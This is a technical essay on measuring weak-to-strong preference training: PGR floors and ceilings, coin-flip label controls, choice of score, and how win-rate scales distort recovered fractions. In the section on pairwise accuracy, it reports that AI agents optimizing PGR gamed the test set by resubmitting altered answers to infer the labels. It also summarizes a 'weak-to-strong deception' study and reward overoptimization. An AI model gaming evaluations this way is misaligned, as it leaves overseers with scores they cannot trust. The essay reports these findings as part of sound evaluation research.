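A student can beat its ceiling because it had better supervision or a better training method. Here the student is trained with WSPO and the ceiling with DPO, and at the γ of 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues used, WSPO greatly amplifies the change it copies from the weak model. A fair ceiling would also use WSPO, but copy the strong model's own DPO change instead.

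An appendix to the WSPO paper tests this on a 7B base model after SFT, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The SFT model scored 4.7 on Arena-Hard, and ordinary DPO raised it to 11.2. Using WSPO to copy the 7B model's own DPO change back into its SFT version gave 10.9 without exaggerating the change and 15.3 with γ at 0.1, so exaggeration alone added about four points. But the student that learned from the 1.5B model's change scored 27.7. With the SFT model as the floor, the student's PGR is 3.54 if the ceiling is the DPO score of 11.2, and 2.17 if it is the WSPO score of 15.3, both calculated from the published scores.

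The method explains part of the excess but leaves much of it unexplained. It is odd that the large model learns better from the small model's change than from its own. Perhaps the small model's change was bigger or simpler, and so easier to exaggerate in a way that the judge prefers. Zhu and colleagues say that their study does not explain the amplification.

For the same base model, the ceiling can also be the best known recipe, represented by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which the developer trained from the same pretrained model. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the SFT version of the base model scored 5.3 on Arena-Hard, its DPO version 10.7, the WSPO student 29.0 and Qwen2-7B-Instruct 39.7. The student therefore recovered 4.39 times the gap between SFT and DPO, but only 0.69 of the gap between SFT and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The second figure is a better measure of how good the student is, but a less fair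 test of the weak supervision, because the developer had far more data and a much longer training process.

### Weak labels against human labels

The experiment by Tao and Li avoids most of these problems, because the student and the ceiling differ only in the source of their labels. They filtered HH-RLHF to 100,000 training examples and 11,000 test examples. The labeller was OPT-125M, and the students were four OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families.

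The main score is the gold reward, the average grade that a separate reward model gives to a student's responses. Tao and Li used a public reward model built on Mistral-7B, and found the same pattern with two other reward models. The gold reward of the smallest student, OPT-1.3B, rose from about 2.2 before training to 4.63 with human labels and 4.84 with weak labels. Tao and Li do not calculate PGR, but with the starting model as the floor it is 1.08. The Mistral-7B student scored 7.19 with human labels and 7.90 with weak labels. Weak labels also did better for the larger OPT students, and on a second task, summarizing Reddit posts.

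GPT-4 also compared the weakly supervised and human-supervised versions of five students on 100 prompts. The weakly supervised version won about half the time for each student. Like the gold reward results, this suggests that the two kinds of labels are about equally good, though a test on 100 prompts could easily miss a modest difference.

There is good evidence that weak labels match human labels, but less evidence that they beat them. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, a small difference compared with the variation between splits. With another 125M-parameter model as the labeller, the weak labels did slightly worse than human labels for this student (4.55). The best evidence for an advantage is that weak labels nearly always score higher across students and tasks.

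The choice of labeller also made surprisingly little difference. OPT-1.3B did about equally well with labels from models of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the 125M model's labels worked better than those from GPT-4, which was only prompted. Cutting the human-labelled share of the data to one sixteenth hardly hurt performance. Tao and Li conclude that small labellers are good enough, but these results may also mean that the labels themselves hardly matter.

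### Labels that contradict people

Tao and Li tested this more directly. OPT-125M agreed with the human annotators on only 60.6% of pairs. They trained OPT-1.3B on three sets of its labels: all of them, only those that matched the human choice, and only those that contradicted it. The gold reward rose by 2.61 with all the labels and by 2.56 with the matching ones. With the contradicting labels, it still rose by 1.79, which is 69% of the gain with all the labels.

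They attribute this to noise in the human labels. The gold reward model also preferred the weak model's choice in 44.3% of the contradicting pairs, and GPT-4 did in 46%. They conclude that the weak model sometimes judges better than people do. They also find that it mostly errs on close calls. When they asked GPT-4 the same question ten times about each of 100 contradicting pairs, its majority answer received 66% of the votes on average, compared with about 62% expected from ten coin flips.

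People do disagree about such pairs, so the human labels must contain some noise. But on the contradicting pairs, the weak model's labels were right only 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and the response the humans chose had a gold reward 0.36 higher on average. Over the whole dataset, the chosen response led the rejected one by 1.52 with human labels and by 1.23 with weak labels. By the study's own standard, the human labels were better. Noise in them can explain why the two students ended up close together, but not why the contradicting labels helped so much, since those were even noisier.

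The alternative is that SFT and DPO help almost regardless of the labels. OPT-1.3B was a raw pretrained model with a gold reward of 2.2, while even the responses that people had rejected averaged 4.23. Imitating nearly any response in the dataset should improve such a model. SFT does seem to account for a good part of the improvement. With weak labels, DPO raised the gold reward by 1.61 without SFT and by 2.61 after it.

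Another experiment by Tao and Li shows that the extreme form of this alternative is wrong. They reversed the human labels on a random 39.4% of the pairs, the same share on which the weak model had disagreed with the humans. Training on these reversed pairs alone lowered the gold reward by 0.69. Training on the whole dataset with the same pairs reversed raised it by only 1.69, compared with 2.61 for weak labels that agreed with the humans equally often. Mistakes on random pairs are therefore more harmful than mistakes on close ones.

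Comparing the training sets suggests what drives the result. The training data figures in the first two rows are estimates from the averages for the human labels. Everything else comes from Tao and Li.

| Labels used to train OPT-1.3B | Mean gold reward of chosen responses | Chosen minus rejected | Student's gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, all reversed | 4.23 | −1.5 | 1.53 |
| Human labels, 39.4% reversed at random | 5.16 | 0.3 | 3.91 |
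| Weak labels that contradict the humans | 5.17 | −0.36 | 4.01 |
| All weak labels | 5.63 | 1.23 | 4.84 |
| Human labels | 5.77 | 1.52 | 4.63 |
| Weak labels that match the humans | 5.93 | 2.27 | 4.78 |

The student's score mostly follows the quality of the chosen responses. In the second and third rows, the chosen responses are equally good and the students score about the same, even though one set of labels slightly favors better responses on average and the other slightly favors worse ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also found, from theory and experiments, that the quality of the chosen responses matters most to DPO's results and that the rejected responses matter less. Six training sets of different sizes cannot prove the point, but they make the contradicting-label result much easier to explain, since those labels selected decent text for a model that wrote badly.

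### The uninformative-label control

Separating the two explanations would require training OPT-1.3B on the same pairs with the chosen response picked by a coin flip. Reversed labels would not work, because they contain as much information as correct labels and train the model toward the opposite preferences. If the model trained on random labels ended up near 4.84, the labels would hardly matter, whereas a result near 2.2 would mean that nearly all the gain was due to them.

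In theory, coin-flip labels should cancel out in the DPO stage. Let d be the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair. Each response is equally likely to be marked as chosen, so the expected loss is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

This is lowest when d is 0, which is its value at the start of training. So DPO on coin flips teaches no preference on average, and the student should stay close to its SFT version. In practice the student can still drift, because it can memorize the random labels of particular pairs, and because the loss does not stop both responses from becoming more or less likely together. That is a reason to run the control rather than assume that SFT alone would give the same score.

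Existing results allow a rough guess at how a student trained on meaningless labels would score in Tao and Li's experiment. The student scored 1.53 when none of the labels were right according to the humans, and 3.91 when 60.6% were. Linear interpolation gives about 3.5 for a student with half the labels right. The contradicting labels were close to coin flips by GPT-4's judgement, and the student trained on them scored 4.01. If the true score is between 3.5 and 4.01, meaningless labels would produce between half and three quarters of the gain from human labels. PGR from the uninformative-label floor would be about 1.2 to 1.3, so the weak labels would still match the human ones. But the gap they recovered would be only 0.6 to 1.1 points of gold reward instead of 2.4.

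Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) included a control with random preferences in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write several summaries of each patient's hospital stay, and an automatic verifier checked every claim against the patient's records. The verifier was a noisy supervisor, since only about 29% of the claims it flagged with high confidence as contradicting the records actually did. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the better-supported summaries. For the control, they drew two random summaries for each of the same 1,513 prompts and chose the preferred one at random.

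The verifier marked 10.7% of the starting model's claims as contradicting the records, compared with 10.1% after SFT on the chosen summaries, 10.3% with random pairs and 1.3% with verifier-guided pairs. By this measure, the labels account for nearly all of the improvement. The corresponding rates from GPT-4o, which was not used to build the pairs, were 11.6%, 10.0%, 10.2% and 7.4%. By GPT-4o's rates, random pairs produced about a third of the improvement, but the three random-pair models differed enough from each other to make that share uncertain. Under both evaluators, the random-pair model's rate is close to the SFT-only model's, as the theory predicts.

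Outside text generation, random training signals helped in one study but not in another. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems. Ordering the pairs by a measure of how the model's uncertainty varied over the solution raised average accuracy by 3.12 points. Ordering them at random raised it by 1.87, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Ordering them by the model's confidence raised it by only 0.91. SFT on the same pool of correct solutions raised it by 1.65, so random preferences again did about as well as imitation. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that random extra rewards did not improve coding agents, whose average accuracy was 31.0% without them, 30.9% with them and 33.2% with informative rewards.

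Whether training helps regardless of the labels seems to depend on how the text in the dataset compares with what the model already writes. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the chosen responses from weaker models, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 24.9 to 8.9. DPO on the same pairs raised it to 26.3. Since imitating the chosen responses hurt the model, the gain must come from the preferences. Training the model to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model from the same family raised its average over eight benchmarks by 0.4 points, while reversing the pairs lowered it by 0.7. In a toy experiment with a 3B model, they rewarded the number of bold headings. Pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed the model's average number of headings, from 5.9 to 6.1, but pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected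 one raised it to 81.

The control therefore matters most when the student starts as a raw pretrained model, as in Tao and Li's experiment with OPT. For a polished chat model that trains on weaker text, the starting model is probably a good enough floor.

WSPO needs a different version of the control because it does not use pairs. A researcher could train the weak model with DPO on coin-flip labels and transfer the resulting change to the strong model. Zhu and colleagues did not do this, but two of their results suggest it would be worth doing. When the weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and DPO had not improved it at all, transferring the change from its DPO training still raised the 7B chat model's Arena-Hard score from 39.7 to 45.0. When they ran WSPO on the rejected responses from UltraFeedback instead of the chosen ones, the student kept about 55% of its gain, according to the second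 judge. The first result might mean that the small model had learned something useful that it was too weak to show. It might also mean that part of WSPO's effect has little to do with the quality of the weak model's preferences.

A student that beats the coin-flip model has learned something from the labels, but not necessarily what makes a response good. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) finds that when all the chosen responses come from one model and all the rejected ones from another, DPO can learn irrelevant differences between the two models' writing, which can limit its results. Assigning labels by coin flip removes their link to these differences as well as to quality. Comparing the student with the control therefore shows how much it learned from the labels, but the judge still has to determine whether its responses improved.

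### When a ceiling is too weak to divide by

A ceiling is usable only if it beats the starting model, on the same score, by clearly more than the uncertainty in the difference. Beating the weak supervisor is not enough. To measure how much the labels contributed, a researcher also needs the ceiling to clearly beat the strong model trained on uninformative labels.

A study that reports a weak floor can quickly check it by calculating the PGR of the untouched starting model. If that PGR is close to 1 or higher, the study should not report a recovered fraction for the student. Qwen2-7B-Instruct fails this check on all four of the WSPO study's scores, with values from 0.94 to 1.01. The Llama repeat shows why the check should serve as a warning and not replace the main rule. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, its starting model gets 0.71, which is still a large head start, but the ceiling is 5.7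 points higher, so the gap between them can be used as a denominator. Tao and Li's ceiling is also well above their starting model, but it is unknown whether it is far enough above a coin-flip model.

A ceiling that passes can still be too low for a particular student. If the student scores clearly higher than the ceiling, the researcher should retrain the ceiling with the student's method and the same amount of tuning. If the student is still ahead, the researcher should report the two gains in points and describe the "ceiling" as a baseline that the student beat.

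## Choosing what to score

After choosing a floor and a ceiling, a researcher still has to choose a score for comparing the three models. Studies of weak-to-strong preference training use four kinds: accuracy at predicting which of two existing responses people prefer, the gold reward of newly written responses, success at a task that a program can check, and comparisons or grades from people or an LLM judge. Measuring accuracy takes the least work because the model doesn't have to write anything. The main problem is that accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well the model writes.

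### Accuracy on preference pairs

Accuracy is a sensible score for a reward model, which is built to predict preferences. Researchers can also calculate it for a writing model, which assigns a probability to any text. They count the model as correct if it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used this score for students trained with DPO or SimPO. Their dataset pairs a more harmful response with a less harmful one. They trained each weak model on 4,000 pairs with the true labels, had it label another 4,000 for the student, and tested every model on a further 4,000. The ceiling was the strong model trained on the first 4,000. The weak models in the main experiments came mostly from the GPT-2 family, and the strongest student was Mistral-7B.

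When Yang and colleagues trained reward models this way, the students usually beat their supervisors. With SimPO, students of the two smallest GPT-2 models did worse than their supervisors, so PGR would be negative wherever the ceiling was above the floor. Students of better supervisors gained only in some cases. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so some of the small differences may be noise.

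This score is weak evidence of what a model would write. In one of their test pairs, a user asks how to steal electricity from a utility company. The rejected response lists methods, and the preferred one suggests legal ways to get affordable energy. Mistral-7B trained on true labels gave the preferred response a 99% chance of being better, and the student supervised by GPT-2 gave it 53%. Both count as correct. Neither model had to answer the user, so the score doesn't show whether either would have helped with the theft.

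The same caution applies to the study's main finding, which Yang and colleagues call weak-to-strong deception. When they added a second training goal that conflicted with harmlessness, many of the student's new mistakes were on pairs that the strong model could judge confidently and the weak model could not. This pattern of ranking errors is worrying, but no model wrote anything deceptive.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the same kind of accuracy in popular preference-trained chat models. Most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets, where guessing usually gives 50%. Zephyr-7B-DPO got 54% with log-probabilities averaged over the length of the response, and 42% with total log-probabilities. Yet developers were using these models because they wrote well for their time.

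This is partly because DPO changes probabilities relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a thousandth of the probability of the rejected one, perhaps because the preferred response is much longer. If training makes the preferred response 20 times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the preferred response is still only a twenty-fifth as likely as the rejected one. The model then ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward but incorrectly by raw probability. Tao and Li's labeller used implicit reward, while Yang and colleagues used raw probabilities even for DPO, so their accuracies are not comparable.

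Even perfect training can leave the order wrong. If a share s of raters prefers the first response, Chen and colleagues show that the ideal DPO model has

probability ratio = reference model's ratio × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β)

When three quarters of raters are in favour, s/(1 − s) is 3. A β of 0.5 then multiplies the reference model's ratio by 9, which is far too little to overcome a factor of 1,000, while a β of 0.1 multiplies it by about 59,000. Two models trained on the same preferences can therefore differ in accuracy just because their developers chose different β values.

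Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate. The two rose together early in training, while the model was still close to its reference, but became anti-correlated once it had moved too far away. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) suggests a likely reason: DPO fits only the pairs it receives, and its performance can suffer when the model's own outputs differ from them. An accuracy-based PGR is therefore least trustworthy for methods that move the student far from its reference, such as WSPO with a small γ, and could even fall while the writing improves.

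The training loss is no better as a substitute. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs an example in which a model with a DPO loss of 0.51 wins 54% of comparisons with the original model, while one with a worse loss of 0.78 wins 67%.

The choice of test pairs can also reverse which training method scores better, even for reward models. Le and colleagues trained Llama reward models on weak labels for a dataset called HelpSteer3. On HelpSteer3's own test pairs, plain training on the weak labels had a PGR of 0.32, while a version that rewards confident predictions had −0.40. On pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, the version that rewards confidence had an accuracy of 61.02%, compared with 52.96% for the weak model and 60.98% for the strong model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels. That works out to a PGR of 1.00, and the same calculation gives 0.18 for plain training.

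Some evidence suggests that more accurate reward models are more useful. Le and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of four candidate responses, and in all three comparisons the methods ranked in the same order as on pairwise accuracy. The top method picked the best response 45% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But picking from four texts optimizes against a reward model much less than training a writing model on it does. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, warns that higher benchmark scores may not lead to better-aligned writing models, and leaves testing this to future work.

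Wen and colleagues had AI agents optimize PGR itself on chat preferences, and the agents reached 0.97. All the benchmarks were two-way classification, and the trial on a production model used another preference dataset. Neither they nor anyone else has reported whether the gains carry over to generated text. The study also shows how easy it is to game accuracy on a fixed test set. Some agents changed their answer on one test pair, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from whether PGR went up.

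### Gold reward

Gold reward, which Tao and Li used to compare weak labels with human ones, at least applies to text that the model has written.

The zero point and unit of a reward are both arbitrary. Because units differ, a gain of 2 points on one reward model may be smaller than a gain of 1 on another. Neither choice affects PGR, because the subtractions cancel any added constant and the division cancels the unit.

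The zero point can also differ between prompts, because reward models learn only from comparisons of responses to the same prompt. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every response about cooking without changing any of its predictions. Such offsets also cancel in PGR, but only if all three models answer the same prompts. If the student's set contained more cooking questions than the ceiling's, PGR would rise even if the student wrote no better. Raw gains, unlike PGR, depend on the reward model's unit, so a study that reports them should also give a familiar comparison, such as the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in its dataset.

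A harder problem is that training can raise a reward model's score while making the text worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized a writing model's output against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, but the gold reward rose for a while and then fell. When they optimized by sampling many responses and keeping the best, the gain in gold reward roughly followed

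gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a reflects how useful the small reward model is at first, and b reflects how quickly its mistakes catch up with the writer. In a 2024 follow-up, Rafailov and colleagues found similar declines with DPO, sometimes before the first pass through the data was complete.

The small reward models in this experiment have the same role as a weak supervisor, so we can use such a curve to illustrate its effect on PGR. Suppose b is 0.1 for both human and weak labels, while a is 1 for human labels and 0.8 for weak ones. The starting model is the floor, with a gain of 0.

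| Student's distance d | Ceiling's distance d | Student's gain | Ceiling's gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.00 |

Label quality is the same in every row. The third row is the fairest comparison because both models are at their best. In the last row, the researcher stopped the student at its best point but trained the ceiling for too long, so the weak labels appear to recover the whole performance gap. Real DPO curves will have other shapes, but they can distort PGR in the same way. Researchers should therefore save several checkpoints of both models and choose among them using separate prompts. If they use the gold reward to choose, they should say so, since an overseer with only a weak supervisor would not have it.

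The gold reward is protected from this kind of optimization only if it isn't used in training. In the study of hospital summaries by Liu and colleagues, DPO cut the rate of contradicted claims by 88% when measured by the verifier that had selected the training pairs, but by only 36% when measured by GPT-4o (both calculated from the published rates). A recovered fraction based on the verifier would have been much too high.

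Keeping the gold reward model separate is not always enough, because it may have learned the same mistakes as the supervisor. If both learned from annotators who liked long answers, both will give a student high scores for padding its answers.

### Task results

A program can check the outcome of some tasks. For slot filling, Cui and colleagues compare the extracted details with a reference answer. For online shopping, the environment can check whether the agent bought the right product. These scores don't depend on anyone's taste in prose, and a model usually has to do more than write longer answers to overoptimize them.

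*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* applies preference training in three simulated environments: WebShop for online shopping, ScienceWorld for school science experiments and AlfWorld for household tasks. The weak model is Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on expert attempts. It tries each training task several times, and the researchers merge its attempts into a tree, so that attempts that begin with the same actions share a branch. Where two attempts diverge and one ends with a higher score, the two form a preference pair. The researchers train one student, Llama-2-13B, on these pairs with DPO. A second student instead imitates the most promising path that a search algorithm finds in the tree.

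The floor is the weak model. The ceiling is the 13B model fine-tuned on expert attempts and then trained with DPO to prefer those attempts to its own. The PGR rows here are calculated from the published scores:

| | WebShop, reward | WebShop, success | ScienceWorld, reward | ScienceWorld, success | AlfWorld, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (floor) | 47.1 | 87.0 | 41.2 | 55.5 | 44.8 |
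| DPO student | 53.2 | 97.0 | 55.4 | 61.1 | 56.0 |
| Search student | 56.9 | 99.0 | 58.2 | 66.8 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 96.5 | 56.9 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| DPO student's PGR | 0.54 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Search student's PGR | 0.88 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.41 | 0.89 |

The paper's own figure is much lower. It reports that weak supervision recovered "up to 39.4%" of the ceiling's performance, but gives no formula. The number equals (54.9 − 53.6)/(56.9 − 53.6), where 56.9 is the ceiling's average reward on ScienceWorld, 54.9 is a weak-to-strong student's reward in a separate test of training settings, and 53.6 is the reward of the 13B model fine-tuned on expert attempts. If the figure was calculated this way, the floor was a strong model that had already learned from experts, which is a much stricter floor than the weak model, so the 39.4% is not comparable with a PGR from the usual formula.

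WebShop also shows a gap between the scores: the same DPO student's recovered performance is 0.54 by average reward and 1.05 by success rate. The student succeeded on 97% of tasks with an average reward of only 53 out of 100, so success cannot require a perfect purchase and probably means something closer to completing one. In one of the paper's examples, the DPO student buys a product that only partly fits the request and gets half the reward. Average reward is the better score here because buying the wrong product should earn little credit. The success rate also leaves little room for improvement near 100%, and the student beats the ceiling by only one of the 200 test tasks.

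The weak model generated the attempts, but the environment's scores determined which ones the student should prefer. The study therefore shows that a strong model can learn from a weak model's attempts when a reliable grader is available, which is easier than learning from the weak model's judgments.

No such check exists for most writing. A program can test whether a summary mentions the right dates, but a summary that passes can still be almost unreadable.

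### People and LLM judges

The remaining option is to ask a person or an LLM which text is better. This most closely matches what preference training is for. Chen and colleagues call the human win rate the gold standard, but say it is expensive and depends on who the raters are. LLM judges are cheaper, but they have their own biases, including preferences for particular models, and sometimes fail to notice that a response doesn't follow its instructions.

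Calculating a recovered fraction from direct comparisons requires scores for the floor, student and ceiling models from the same kind of comparison. If a judge compares only the student with the ceiling and each wins half the time, the gap has probably closed. But if the student wins 40% of the time, the researcher can't tell whether it recovered most of the gap or none of it, because the judge didn't compare the floor.

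One way to do this is to compare the student and the ceiling with the floor model, which then scores 50% by definition. Afzali and colleagues did this with questions from online forums about academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the students had 7 and 14 billion. A separate preference model compared each trained model's responses with those of its SFT version. On average, models trained on human labels won 53.9% of comparisons, those trained on plain weak labels 55.8%, and those trained on confidence-weighted labels 56.6%.

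Afzali and colleagues don't report PGR for this experiment, but these averages imply 1.49 for plain weak labels and 1.69 for weighted ones. These ratios make the results look more impressive than they are, because they divide by the gain from human labels, which was only 3.9 points over the floor. On the baking questions, the 7B model trained on human labels won 49.1%, which put the ceiling below the floor. On the academic questions, the 14B ceiling won 50.6%, so the weighted student's modest 55.1% gives a PGR of 8.5.

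### Matching the score to the claim

A study should use the score that most directly measures what it claims, then check the result with a second score that is likely to have different errors.

| Claim | Main score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels can train a good reward model | Accuracy on pairs from several datasets | Judged quality of the text from a writer trained on that reward model |
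| The student writes responses that people prefer | Comparisons by people, or by an LLM judge checked against people | Gold reward, or a factual check where the prompts allow one |
| Weak labels work as well as human labels for a given method | Gold reward on the same prompts, from a model kept out of training | Comparisons by people or an LLM judge |
| The student can carry out a task | Reward from the environment, with credit for partial success | Human review of a sample of attempts |

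A second LLM judge is useful, but a different kind of score is a stronger check. In the dialogue experiment by Zhu and colleagues, two judges gave PGRs of 1.21 and 1.20, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one judge. A second judge would not reveal that a student had learned to write in a way that most LLM judges overrate, but a factual check or a panel of human readers might.

If the two scores give clearly different PGRs, the researcher should report both and look at the responses where the scores disagree. Averaging them would hide the difference. The researcher also has to choose the main score before training, because otherwise there may be many PGRs to choose from. The table for the interactive tasks, for example, has two students and five scores, which gives ten PGRs, and the largest is more than twice the smallest.

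## Why win rates and judge scores distort the recovered fraction

Even with the right floor, ceiling and score, the scale can make PGR wrong. PGR is a ratio of differences between scores, and a win rate, for example, can rank three models correctly but misstate how far apart they are.

### PGR needs equal intervals

As with gold reward, multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding a constant to all of them leaves PGR unchanged. Other changes alter PGR even if they keep the models in the same order. With scores of 60, 70 and 80, PGR is 0.50. Squaring the scores gives 3,600, 4,900 and 6,400, and a PGR of 0.46. Taking logarithms of the original scores gives a PGR of 0.54.

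Only a straight-line change to the score scale leaves PGR the same for every possible floor and ceiling. A student halfway between the floor and ceiling has to stay halfway after the change, and any curved change would shift it off the halfway point for some choice of floor and ceiling.

PGR therefore needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of the thing measured, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. If the ceiling beats the floor, a ranking is enough to show whether the student beat the ceiling, because rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot move PGR from one side of 0 or 1 to the other. Such rescaling can still change the size of PGR, so a ranking is not enough to show that the student recovered half the gap.

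### One student, three opponents

The Bradley-Terry model supplies a scale with equal intervals, because a given difference in strength always changes the log-odds of winning by the same amount. Suppose the floor, student and ceiling have strengths of 0, 1 and 2. On this scale the student has recovered exactly half the gap. Now suppose a researcher sees only their win rates against a reference opponent, from a judge that follows the model perfectly:

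| Opponent's strength | Floor's win rate | Student's win rate | Ceiling's win rate | PGR on win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 0.50 |
| −1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 0.68 |

For instance, against the opponent of strength 3, the student is 2 behind, so its win rate is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 11.9%. PGR is then (11.9 − 4.7)/(26.9 − 4.7), or 0.32.

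The distortion comes from the S-shaped curve that relates win rate to strength. At a win rate of p, a small gain in strength raises the win rate by about p(1 − p) times that gain. The multiplier is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.09 at 10%. Against the strong opponent, all three models are on the lower part of the curve, which gets steeper as it rises, so the step from student to ceiling adds twice as many percentage points as the equal step from floor to student. Against the weak opponent, the curve flattens as it rises, so the step from floor to student adds more.

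A more extreme opponent makes the distortion worse, but only up to a limit. For these three models, PGR approaches 0.27 as the opponent gets stronger and 0.73 as it gets weaker. These limits depend on the gap between the floor and the ceiling. With the student still halfway, PGR could range from 0.12 to 0.88 if the gap were 4, but only from 0.45 to 0.55 if it were 0.4.

Using one of the three models as the opponent still distorts PGR. In the example, PGR is 0.61 with the floor as the opponent and 0.39 with the ceiling. The distortion is small when the models are close. Afzali and colleagues found average win rates close to 50% against the floor model, where the curve is almost straight, so converting to log-odds only changes the PGR for confidence-weighted labels from 1.69 to 1.70.

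When all three models usually lose to the opponent, win rates understate a PGR between 0 and 1 and overstate a PGR above 1. When all three usually win, the errors reverse.

### How Arena-Hard computes its scores

Most published results for weak-to-strong writing come from benchmarks with strong opponents, and their "win rates" are based on graded judgments rather than simple counts of wins. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe how Arena-Hard compares each model with its reference opponent, GPT-4-0314. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two responses on a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, with a rough tie in the middle. It does this twice for each of the 500 prompts, swapping the order of the responses, which gives 1,000 judgments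 per model.

A decisive loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), LMSYS's announcement of its benchmark, describes the last step of scoring. The developers use a Bradley-Terry regression to estimate each model's strength, then convert that strength into an expected win rate against GPT-4-0314.

Arena-Hard's final step converts a model's fitted strength relative to GPT-4-0314 into a score, so a score of 29 doesn't mean that the judge preferred the model's response on 29% of prompts. Taking the log-odds of the score recovers the fitted strength.

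That strength still depends on how the developers count the five labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* averages GPT-4's judgments on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1, and gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.666. The same model scores 79.3% on the leaderboard published by Li and colleagues. In log-odds, its lead over GPT-4-0314 is 0.69 by the first method and 1.34 by the second. PGR would stay the same if every model's log-odds shrank by the same factor, but the factor depends on how often a model wins or loses decisively. It also depends on the judge, since LMSYS found that Claude 3 Opus rated one response significantly better much less often than GPT-4 Turbo did.

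### WSPO's results in log-odds

Results for WSPO show how much the scale can matter. WSPO trains a strong model to copy and exaggerate the changes that preference training made to a weak model. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2 base models, the floor is the weak model after DPO, which scores 2.6 on Arena-Hard, and the ceiling is the strong model after DPO, which scores 10.7. The student scores 29.0, so PGR is (29.0 − 2.6)/(10.7 − 2.6), or 3.26.

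The log-odds of the three scores are −3.62, −2.12 and −0.90, which gives

PGR = (−0.90 + 3.62) / (−2.12 + 3.62) = 1.82

The student's win rate is 18.3 points above the ceiling's, which is more than twice the ceiling's 8.1-point lead over the floor. The ceiling's lead is larger when measured in odds, because its odds of winning are about 4.5 times the floor's, while the student's are about 3.4 times the ceiling's.

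The same conversion is possible for the other win rates in this experiment. The PGR values below are all calculated from the published scores:

| Score | Floor | Ceiling | Student | PGR on the score | PGR on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 2.60 | 10.70 | 29.00 | 3.26 | 1.82 |
| Arena-Hard, second judge | 2.20 | 11.20 | 27.70 | 2.83 | 1.64 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 5.56 | 14.06 | 26.77 | 2.50 | 1.79 |
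| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 4.79 | 8.45 | 26.68 | 5.98 | 3.26 |
| MT-Bench | 5.03 | 6.70 | 7.00 | 1.18 | not applicable |

When PGR is computed from win rates, it is 3.26 on Arena-Hard and 2.50 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. On log-odds, the values are 1.82 and 1.79, so part of the gap came from the scale. The raw AlpacaEval 2 score is still an outlier at 3.26, so the conversion doesn't remove every difference between benchmarks. The student beats its ceiling in every row, and changing to another scale that preserves the order can't alter that.

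The conversion can also raise PGR. If the floor is the strong model after SFT (5.3) and the ceiling is Qwen2-7B-Instruct (39.7), the student's PGR on Arena-Hard rises from 0.69 to 0.81. All of these models usually lose to GPT-4-0314, so the win rates understated this PGR, which is below 1, and overstated the earlier one, which was above 1.

### AlpacaEval 2 and the average over prompts

In AlpacaEval 2, the judge gives the probability that it prefers the model's response to the opponent's, and the raw win rate is the average of this probability. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, compute the length-controlled version with a logistic regression. Leaving out the part for response length, the predicted win rate on a prompt x is

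σ(θ_model − θ_opponent + (ψ_model − ψ_opponent) × γ_x)

The θ terms are the models' general strengths, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect some models more than others. As before, σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The published score is the average of these predictions over all prompts.

On each prompt, the log-odds are a sum of strengths and difficulty. The benchmark converts them to win rates before averaging, so the log-odds of the average win rate don't equal the average log-odds.

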